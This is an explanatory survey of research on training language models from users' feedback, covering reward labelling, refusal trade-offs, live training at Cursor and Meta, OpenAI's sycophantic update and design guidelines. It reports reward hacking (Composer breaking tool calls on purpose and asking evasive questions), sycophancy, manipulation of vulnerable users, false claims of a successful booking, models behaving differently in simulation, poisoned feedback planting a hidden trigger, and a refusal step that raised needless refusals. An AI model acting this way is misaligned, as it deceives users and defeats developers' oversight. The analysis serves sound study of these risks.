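Users also judge by their own aims, whereas paid raters follow written guidelines. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't make the recipe wrong for other users. In the paper, an AI model sorted real complaints and corrections and classified only 47.9% as applicable to all users with the same question.

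Praise can be misleading too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Some users praised the model for breaking its safety rules, to encourage it to go further.

### From follow-up messages to satisfaction levels

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions, without paying anyone to compare answers. The reactions came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and users who got free access in return for sharing their logs. The researchers first removed conversations that software would struggle to judge from the text alone, such as those involving images or web searches. They then had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% carried no explicit judgement of the previous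 answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Complaints are more common than praise because a user with a bad answer still needs a good one, while a satisfied user can leave.

For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction.

| Level | Example of the user's next message | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
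| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | none |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, had to choose "neutral" unless there was strong evidence for another label. This keeps the software from treating every new question as approval. However, the labelling prompt makes an exception for unclear messages, where the model may judge the quality of the answer and label a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some labels may therefore reflect the model's assessment instead of the user's, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many.

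The next step recovers approval that users didn't express. Suppose a user asks about a formula, follows up with a related question, and then writes "perfect, that's clear now". The answer to the first question was probably good too. The software looks for neutral messages within two turns of a positive one and relabels them as positive if a numerical comparison finds the two messages similar enough in meaning. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. A check of 20 examples supported the reasoning in 90% of them, but with so few examples the true rate could be as low as 70%.

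These figures imply that about 55,000 of the final 186,000 labels (29%) are positive. In the first sample, only about 6% of the messages with an explicit judgement were positive. Most of the positive labels must therefore come from the broader "engagement" level, the exception in the prompt or the recovery step, rather than from users saying they were satisfied.

The last step deals with complaints about justified refusals. If someone asks for help with a crime and calls the refusal useless, training on the raw label would teach the reward model that refusing was wrong. So gpt-oss-120b rereads the negative examples to find refusals of harmful requests, and the software corrects their labels. This affected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. The software then drops the messages that are still neutral.

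The reward model learns from the order of the four remaining levels. For each answer $x$, it predicts the probability that the user's satisfaction $y$ is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and adds them up:

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k).$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, this model learns from unpaired answers.

Peng and colleagues used a reward model trained on the filtered feedback to select the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt, then used these selections to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a reward model trained on conventional preference pairs. They also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

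### What 572 labels changed

To test the last two steps, Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller of their two reward models without them. The table shows how often each version preferred the right answer in a pair. In the last two columns, each pair contains one refusal.

| Version | Chat | Maths | Code | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
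| Without recovered approvals | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without corrected refusals | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrected refusals, the reward model almost always scored an answer higher than a refusal, even when the request was harmful. With them, it usually scored a justified refusal higher, but it also scored a needless refusal higher in 28% of the harmless cases, up from 3%. A chatbot trained on these rewards would probably refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Peng and colleagues present the step as an improvement and don't discuss this drawback.

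The step made the reward model favour refusals, but it also made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, with average accuracy across them rising from about 63% to 81%. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the product. If one request in 100 is harmful, then for every 10,000 requests the corrections would fix about 62 wrong preferences for a harmful answer and create about 2,475 wrong preferences for a refusal. The trade is then worthwhile only if the first kind of error is at least 40 times as bad as the second. Giving instructions for a weapon could easily be that much worse than a needless refusal, but telling a rude joke probably isn't. Real requests will also differ from the benchmark's, so a developer should measure both error rates on the product's own traffic.

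So few labels could matter this much because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of WildChat's answers were refusals. At that rate, 186,000 examples would include fewer than 1,860 refusals, and the 572 corrections would cover more than 30% of them.

The effect of the other step, recovering approvals, is harder to interpret. It made the model worse at recognising justified refusals when the refusal labels were uncorrected (39.7% to 28.5%), but much better once they were corrected (68.3% to 90.4%). The approvals may mostly concern ordinary answers, which would explain the fall but not the rise. Peng and colleagues report one result per version, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

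Meta had less success with a similar filter. Han and colleagues saw that their heart predictor sometimes penalised valid refusals, and used a small safety classifier to remove the examples responsible, but this helped only marginally. One likely reason is that people rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the filtered data still contained few examples of refusals that users liked. They left most of the data unfiltered and added a separate safety reward, trained on experts' judgements. This makes the balance between hearts and safety easier to adjust, because a developer can change the weight of the safety reward without relabelling anything.

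### Thanks for a failed attempt

A polite user can thank a system that has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this problem with a small language model that shopped online for simulated users. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a filter had accepted based on the user's reaction.

The first filter was trained on WildReward's dataset. In a separate check, it scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second filter, trained on labels from a larger model, often made the same mistake. In three of five runs, it accepted one to three failed attempts on the first night, and the shopping model almost stopped buying anything.

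Kongsilp's third filter first checks whether a message is a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as approval, compared with 15.8% for the second filter. The 1.0% is probably too low, because the instructions for labelling the filter's training data included an example almost identical to one of the simulated messages. The filter also accepted fewer real approvals (59% instead of 70%), which left the model with about two successful attempts a day to learn from. Four of the five runs did well for two weeks, but by day 60 they had lost most of their gains. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The shortage of examples may not be the only cause, because runs in an earlier experiment had even fewer and kept their gains for the two weeks they lasted.

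A filter that interprets users' messages perfectly still accepts failed conversations when users can't see the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't check whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. They sincerely thanked it anyway, and the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the filter accepted. Software can avoid this only by checking the outcome, for example by looking up the booking.

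### Is the feedback too noisy to train on?

Liu and colleagues tested whether users' complaints are useful for training. They took requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one using the complaint and one from scratch. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat conversations.

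| Test | Model | Answers from scratch | Answers using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench | Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped with short questions but hurt with detailed ones. A second source of conversations gave the same result on WildBench and almost no difference on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when a request already says exactly what the user wants. The training paired the improved answer with the original request and left out the complaint, so in the pasta example the model would learn to give everyone a vegan recipe.

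Some of the noise also came from the software that detected feedback. When Liu and colleagues checked it against conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a year later. They kept only complaints that should apply to every user, then asked a large model and a small one to revise 1,000 answers with and without the complaint. The large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The small model improved from 26% to 53%. The complaints therefore contained information that the models often missed on their own.

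AI judges often missed the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem and asked another AI model to choose between the two revisions. It preferred the fixed answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's, although it could also call a tie. In a related test, revisions made without feedback changed the style more often than the substance, and the judge may have been favoring those style changes.

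These results from real conversations are weaker evidence than they appear. An AI model compared each revision with the complaint to decide whether the problem had been fixed, which favours revisions written in response to the complaint. Its verdicts also agreed only modestly with a human annotator's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a program, so they knew what a correct revision had to change. Human and AI verdicts agreed well in this experiment, and feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

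Both studies can be right because they tested different uses of feedback. A complaint can help a model fix its current answer and still be poor training data for answering other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed more than half of the complaints because they were personal, while Liu and colleagues kept them. Biased judges may explain part of Liu and colleagues' negative result, but probably not all of it, since scores from the same judge improved on MT-Bench.

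Neither study shows whether carefully filtered complaints help in training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, offer some evidence that they can. Their method doesn't label the follow-up or rewrite the answer. It calculates how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, then repeats the calculation with the user's next message in view. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

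$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes that word less likely. An unrelated follow-up should change the probabilities very little, so the method partly filters itself.

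Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from a curated subset of WildChat. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their tests, mostly by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on a general chat test but lost about one on hard maths and coding prompts. The other two models barely changed on most tests. The results suggest that training on users' follow-ups can improve a model without much damage elsewhere, but the method can still make one user's preferences the default for everyone.

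Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to keep users' preferences from becoming the model's defaults by splitting each message into parts. A part is a fix if every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, such as a factual correction. It is a refinement if some good answers would satisfy it and others wouldn't, such as making a pasta recipe vegan. The software ignores anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem. Fixes change the model's default answers, while refinements train a separate add-on that reads each new request and draft answer and decides whether the draft needs a similar change. The model does the sorting, so if it mistakes a refinement for a fix, the preference still becomes a default.

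### Thumbs and continued conversations at Meta

Feedback buttons avoid the problem of interpreting text, but they have their own biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and found four biases.

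- **Delayed feedback:** Users often skip a clarifying question and reward the final answer it made possible. The predictor learns to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- **Endings:** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI had to correct in ChatGPT in 2025.
- **Uneven ratios:** The balance of positive and negative reactions varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can score well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.
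- **Earlier turns:** The predictor relies too much on how happy the user already seemed, and too little on the latest answer.

Delayed feedback is a credit assignment problem like the robot in the corridor, except that the reward may arrive several messages late. A fixed delay would not solve this, because some conversations need one clarifying question and others need five.

Version 12 was over-optimised for its reward. A reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, however, its answers won only 43.7% of comparisons. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of people using the product hardly changed. The team has since tried to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. This failure isn't direct evidence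 against thumbs feedback, because the team's main reward came from paid annotators' preferences.

Nie and colleagues nevertheless cite it, along with the four biases, as a reason not to use the predictors as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, which would encourage reward hacking. Annotators' preferences remain the main reward because the team can control their quality. The predictors for thumbs-up and continued conversation only help to rank candidate answers. The software generates several answers to a prompt, scores them and adds the best one to the training data if its score is high enough.

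Ranking suits these signals for two reasons. First, all the candidates belong to the same activity and follow the same earlier turns, so biases from those two sources largely cancel out, though they could return through the minimum score if an activity with many thumbs-ups passes it more easily. Second, the software can choose only among answers that a model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards whatever raises the score. But ranking doesn't correct the preference for long answers and warm goodbyes, and repeating it over many rounds can still build up a bias. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four answers, for about 10,000 steps, and their model learned to add affectionate goodbyes that attracted hearts.

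In tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement, which measures how much people use the characters. The tests compared whole versions, so they don't show how much the users' signals contributed. Higher engagement also may not mean better answers, since someone may keep chatting because the last answer was wrong.

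## What goes wrong when a model learns to exploit the feedback pipeline?

Adding affectionate goodbyes to collect hearts is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what people wanted. A filter meant to protect training from bad data can also give a model something to exploit. The company behind the code editor Cursor discovered this when it trained its coding model, Composer, on live use.

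Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The filter then removed those examples, so the model never received a negative reward for failing.

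### Why a dropped example beats a penalised one

Cursor has not published its reward values, so suppose a successful task earns +1 and a failed one −1. If Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time, a real attempt has an expected reward of

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4.$$

A dropped example doesn't change the model, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so breaking the call is better than trying.

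The model can learn this exploit without working it out in advance. Its outputs are partly random, so it sometimes breaks a call by accident. Real attempts at these tasks usually fail, and the updates make them less likely on average. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls. The filter removes examples with broken calls, so no update penalises them.

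| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, dropped | Broken call, scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |

Many training methods also subtract an average reward from each score. Suppose the average over all tasks is 0.3. A dropped example still has no effect, so dropping it is now equivalent to a score of 0.3. A task with a 60% chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.2, so training with the filter would favour breaking the call even though the model usually completes the task.

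Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Subtracting an average doesn't change this, because it shifts both scores equally.

The penalty shouldn't cover faults outside the model's control. *Agent World Model* (2026), which describes simulated environments for training agents, gives −1 when the model calls a nonexistent tool or writes malformed arguments, but 0 when a valid call gets an error from the server. In a system where failed tasks score below zero, a model that learned which valid calls make the server fail could use them to get 0 instead of the lower score. A developer can check for this by comparing how often server errors occur on easy and hard tasks.

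In a long task, one bad tool call may hardly affect the outcome. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of one call to a missing tool among hundreds of valid calls. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond as it would if it could see the hint. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) adds a separate reward that compares how cleanly the model used tools in different attempts at the same task.

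### Answers that run out of space

Developers have seen a similar effect with answers cut off by a length limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens. At first, roughly 40% of its answers exceeded that limit. One version of the training counted unfinished answers as wrong, while another dropped them and compared the finished answers only with one another.

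When the software dropped unfinished answers, accuracy among the finished ones rose, but the share of unfinished answers grew steadily and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. Counting unfinished answers as wrong sharply reduced their share. Both versions did equally well when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so dropping unfinished answers had not made the model better at hard problems. *UloRL* (2025) also found that dropping them made answers get longer rapidly, and scored them as wrong instead.

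There is a good reason to drop answers that hit the length limit: the limit can cut off sound reasoning. *DAPO* (2025) warns that penalising such answers adds noise to training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), dropping them helped while the limit was short, but penalising them worked better in the last stage, when the limit was 32,000 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many answers hit the limit that the filter discarded most of each batch and learning stalled. Raising the limit solved the problem.

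Dropping examples is therefore safest when they are rare and the model can't influence which ones the filter removes. But a model can influence the length of its answers and the form of its tool calls. Logging the share of examples each filter drops, separately for easy and hard tasks, would expose the pattern seen at Cursor.

### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without relying on a filter, by asking a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't get a bad score. Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward meant this incentive never reversed, so without a correction the model would have edited less and less.

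Cursor had used a zero reward deliberately in Tab, its autocomplete model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. With a more complicated version of this reward, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

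Staying silent is often right for autocomplete, because nobody asked for the suggestion, but a person who gives Composer a task wants it done. If a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model gets a higher expected reward by asking whenever its edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. A penalty of 0.5 per question would lower that threshold to 25%, but would also discourage questions about unclear requests. Scoring the whole exchange, including the edit that follows the user's reply, would distinguish useful questions from those that only avoid a risky edit. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward, but has not published the new formula.

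### Five hours from feedback to release

Each training cycle for Composer starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version. Cursor's software converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs tests. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy, meaning it comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

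Live training also gets less information from each task than simulation does. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast about a later model, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says that developers can run the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation and compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and a strange answer spoils that person's work. Cursor therefore trains the model in simulation first.

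The release tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists further tests of ambiguous requests, code quality, interruptions and unwanted edits. Testing for opposite mistakes is useful because a model that always asked questions would do well on a test for unwanted edits but badly on CursorBench.

Frequent releases can still hide a slow change. Suppose each version edits 0.5% less often than the one before, too small a drop to notice in a test. After 30 releases, or just over six days, the edit rate would have fallen by 14%. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this.

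In a live comparison, real-time training of Composer 1.5 increased the persistence of its edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users on its own. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative.

Even a real rise in the share of edits that users keep could come from hacking. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits from 80 easy requests and 40% of the edits from 20 risky ones. They keep 80 edits out of 100. If the model instead answers every risky request with a question, users keep 72 edits out of 80. The share rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Developers should therefore track both how often the model makes edits and how often users keep them.

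### Do real users expose hacking sooner?

Jackson and colleagues say that live training gives the model more to exploit but also makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Their colleague Federico Cassano says in the podcast that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there, which is a good reason to observe them in real use.

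However, Cursor's own cases only partly support the argument. Users' reactions to broken tool calls couldn't correct the model while the filter was discarding those examples, and monitoring, not complaints, revealed the evasive questions. Monitoring also works in simulators. While training Composer 2.5 on simulated tasks of restoring deleted code, Cursor used AI agents as monitors and found that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

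Reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward does capture what users want, which is true by definition but does not cover this case. Real users expose a faulty reward only if they notice the problem, object to it and leave a trace that the developer examines.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

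In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

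Giving user ratings more weight in the reward can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the predicted ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

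OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated these causes. Feedback training may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models before any such training, although another researcher did not see it in OpenAI's base models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how feedback training can amplify sycophancy when the reward model learns to score agreement highly, which teaches the policy to agree.

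OpenAI had several warnings or chances to catch the problem before and just after the release.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Good results overall, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users | People seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Two days of monitoring after full release | The behaviour was clearly unacceptable |

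OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the trial had gone well, and later called the release the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The incident partly supports Cursor's argument, because real use revealed within days what the automated tests had missed. But the trial also had real users, and their approval helped the update pass. By the time the problem was clear, the model had reached a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

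OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Blocking releases on testers' judgement addresses the failure most directly, because testers had already warned OpenAI, but no rule let their warning block the release.

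### Models trained on approval

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that users can reward a change that makes a model worse in other ways. Han and colleagues compared three versions of a model in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on predicted hearts increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. The larger weight also caused a bigger drop in the helpfulness score, and both weighted versions scored lower on safety.

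Han and colleagues suggest using the heart predictor as a release check. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. But none of those versions was trained directly on hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a model that has learned to score well on the predictor. Even a perfect predictor would give a high score to a version that earns more hearts without being more useful. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining the predictor with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

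Some users may be much easier to exploit than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as substance abuse, and some approved of answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage the behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

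An average over all users would hardly reveal this. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten with vulnerable users, and the model would behave well in the rest. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. To find the problem, a developer would have to test with the kinds of users who might reward bad behaviour.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's response, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. These users didn't know about the failure, so they couldn't file a bug report like the one in the Cursor example. As in the earlier customer-service test, the software has to check the outcome itself.

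Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training did not reliably solve the problem. The model behaved better in some settings but learned subtler manipulation in others. A likely reason is that removing conversations did not penalize the model for them, while harmful answers that the judge missed kept their good ratings. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

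Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and the simulated users' background descriptions included hints about who was gullible. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such feedback but doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. Real chatbots may get similar hints from a user's earlier messages or a memory feature.

### Planted feedback

Malicious users, unlike vulnerable ones, might teach a model bad behaviour on purpose. A few contributors could try to plant a hidden rule that changes the model's answers only when a particular marker appears, so the problem wouldn't show up in ordinary use.

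*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in a system that improves an agent by editing a file of written instructions. The software compares the agent's answers with reference answers, proposes edits, and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on a separate validation set. The simulated attacker could supply some of the tasks and reference answers but couldn't directly change the model or the file.

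In one lightly poisoned run on short factual questions, the software wrote the planted rule into its instructions several times, but no version with the rule scored high enough on a clean validation set to replace the existing one. In each of three heavily poisoned runs, the software adopted a version with the rule. The final instructions produced the planted answer for all 200 marked test questions and none of the 200 ordinary ones. In the one run that had an unpoisoned counterpart, accuracy on ordinary questions was normal, at 169 correct out of 200 compared with 171 for the counterpart.

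A clean validation set contains no marked questions, so it can't measure what the rule does. In the lightly poisoned run, the validation set stopped the rule only because the versions containing it weren't good enough overall. The software accepts or rejects several edits together, so a harmful edit that doesn't affect ordinary answers can be accepted along with a useful one. Koh and colleagues suggest checking each edit's contribution and recording its source, but they have not tested these defences.

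The attack was less successful on spreadsheet tasks, where none of the three runs kept the exact rule. The software tended to turn specific values into general advice, and it limited the number of edits at each step. Neither feature was designed as a defence, and both could also remove legitimate rules.

These experiments poisoned reference answers rather than users' ratings, and changed written instructions rather than a model's weights. But Koh and colleagues cite earlier work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoned preference labels planted hidden behaviour in a trained model. Written instructions are easier to repair, since deleting the planted rule stopped the behaviour without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. A network's weights contain no such rule to delete, but if the software has stored the source of each label, the developer can still remove the suspect contributor's data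 and retrain from an earlier version.

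## What should design guidelines require of the interface, and what evidence supports them?

A developer can remove a suspect contributor's data only if the system recorded who gave each label. Many other repairs depend on how designers lay out the screen. Software can't separate a tie from "can't tell" if both share a button, and it can't match a complaint to one part of an answer if the form has no field for specifying which part. Shi argues that alignment research often treats the feedback interface as an implementation detail, although it affects data quality.

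Several organisations publish design guidelines that cover feedback, but most state a goal without specifying a design. Very few are based on experiments that measured the feedback people gave or the system that learned from it.

### What the published guidelines ask for

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out Microsoft's 18 guidelines for products that use AI. Seven concern feedback and what the system does with it. The paper's examples come from people who tested the guidelines on real products.

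| Guideline | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Support efficient correction | An easy way to edit or recover when the system is wrong | "Tap to Edit" under a reminder that a voice assistant has just created |
| 13. Learn from user behavior | Personalisation from people's actions over time | New song recommendations after each song that the user adds |
| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Few disruptive changes | A music app that refreshes one list of songs and leaves the list above it alone |
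| 15. Encourage granular feedback | A way to state preferences during normal use | Marking a single email as important |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Immediate information about how an action affects future behaviour | A notice that hiding an advert changes which adverts appear later |
| 17. Provide global controls | Settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves | A switch that lets a photo app use location history |
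| 18. Notify users about changes | News of added or updated capabilities | Small callouts for new features in a navigation app |

Guidelines 9 and 17 are easy to confuse. In an early version, several evaluators treated changes to settings as corrections, so the team added the word "global" to guideline 17. A system that learns from corrections has the same difficulty telling the two apart. Someone who moves one reminder from 9:00 to 8:30 may want every morning reminder half an hour earlier, or may just have an early train that day. If the interface offers both a one-time correction and a global setting, the person can show which they mean.

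Amershi and colleagues started with 168 recommendations from industry, research papers and public articles. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped any that were too vague, too specific to one kind of product or not specific to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples in 13 products and merged or removed guidelines until 18 remained. Two of the removed guidelines were directly about learning. One was to limit how much the system experiments, and the other was to be especially conservative at the beginning. The team considered both important for the model but hard to observe in an interface. Inspecting screens tends to miss such rules.

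Next, 49 design practitioners checked the guidelines against 20 popular products. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, and 89 that fell in between. In another 106 cases, they said the guideline didn't apply. Products broke the guideline on global controls much more often than they followed it. The guideline on cautious updating was harder to assess, and one participant pointed out that a single session was too short to judge it.

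This process shows that practitioners can understand the guidelines and find examples of them, but it doesn't show that following them improves the feedback a product collects. Microsoft (2019) presents them as cards for discussion, which designers need not use as a checklist. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* adds that the tests covered graphical interfaces, and that voice control and high-stakes uses such as semi-autonomous vehicles may need modified versions. Supervising a robot arm with a SpaceMouse also differs greatly from using the products in the tests.

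Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* divides guideline 15 into four design patterns. A product can encourage ratings of any output, request ratings of selected outputs, let people report inappropriate content, or reuse public ratings and interaction data. Reusing data requires no extra effort from users, but the data can be misleading if people meant it for another purpose, as Meta found with hearts.

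Google's equivalent is the *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from its People + AI Research (PAIR) team. Its *Feedback + Control* chapter advises designers to collect feedback that the model can use, to tell people what their feedback will achieve and when, and to balance automation with control. The advice about timing fills a gap in Microsoft's list. Someone who corrects a chatbot and sees the same mistake a minute later may conclude that feedback is pointless, even though the next training run is weeks away. PAIR also recommends telling people from the start that the product may need their feedback to improve. Explore AI Ethics, which describes the Guidebook for practitioners, says that the recommendations draw on data and insights, but that doesn't show whether the advice works.

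*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) is the most recent broad set of recommendations for robots. Its 19 authors, including Baraka and Idrees, developed it through discussions at and after three workshops at a human-robot interaction conference. It recommends that researchers treat teachers as people who get tired and make mistakes, and that they get more from less data, computing and human effort. It also recommends that robots and people learn from each other, and that researchers take the risks of teachable robots seriously.

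One set of design guidelines for robots that learn from people lists 12 desirable properties, several of which concern the interface. Teaching should require little effort or training, and people should always know what the robot needs from them and be able to understand how it learns. A household robot should also choose whom to ask, for example the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car. If someone teaches the robot something dangerous, a safety check should block the action, and a warning could help the person teach more safely next time.

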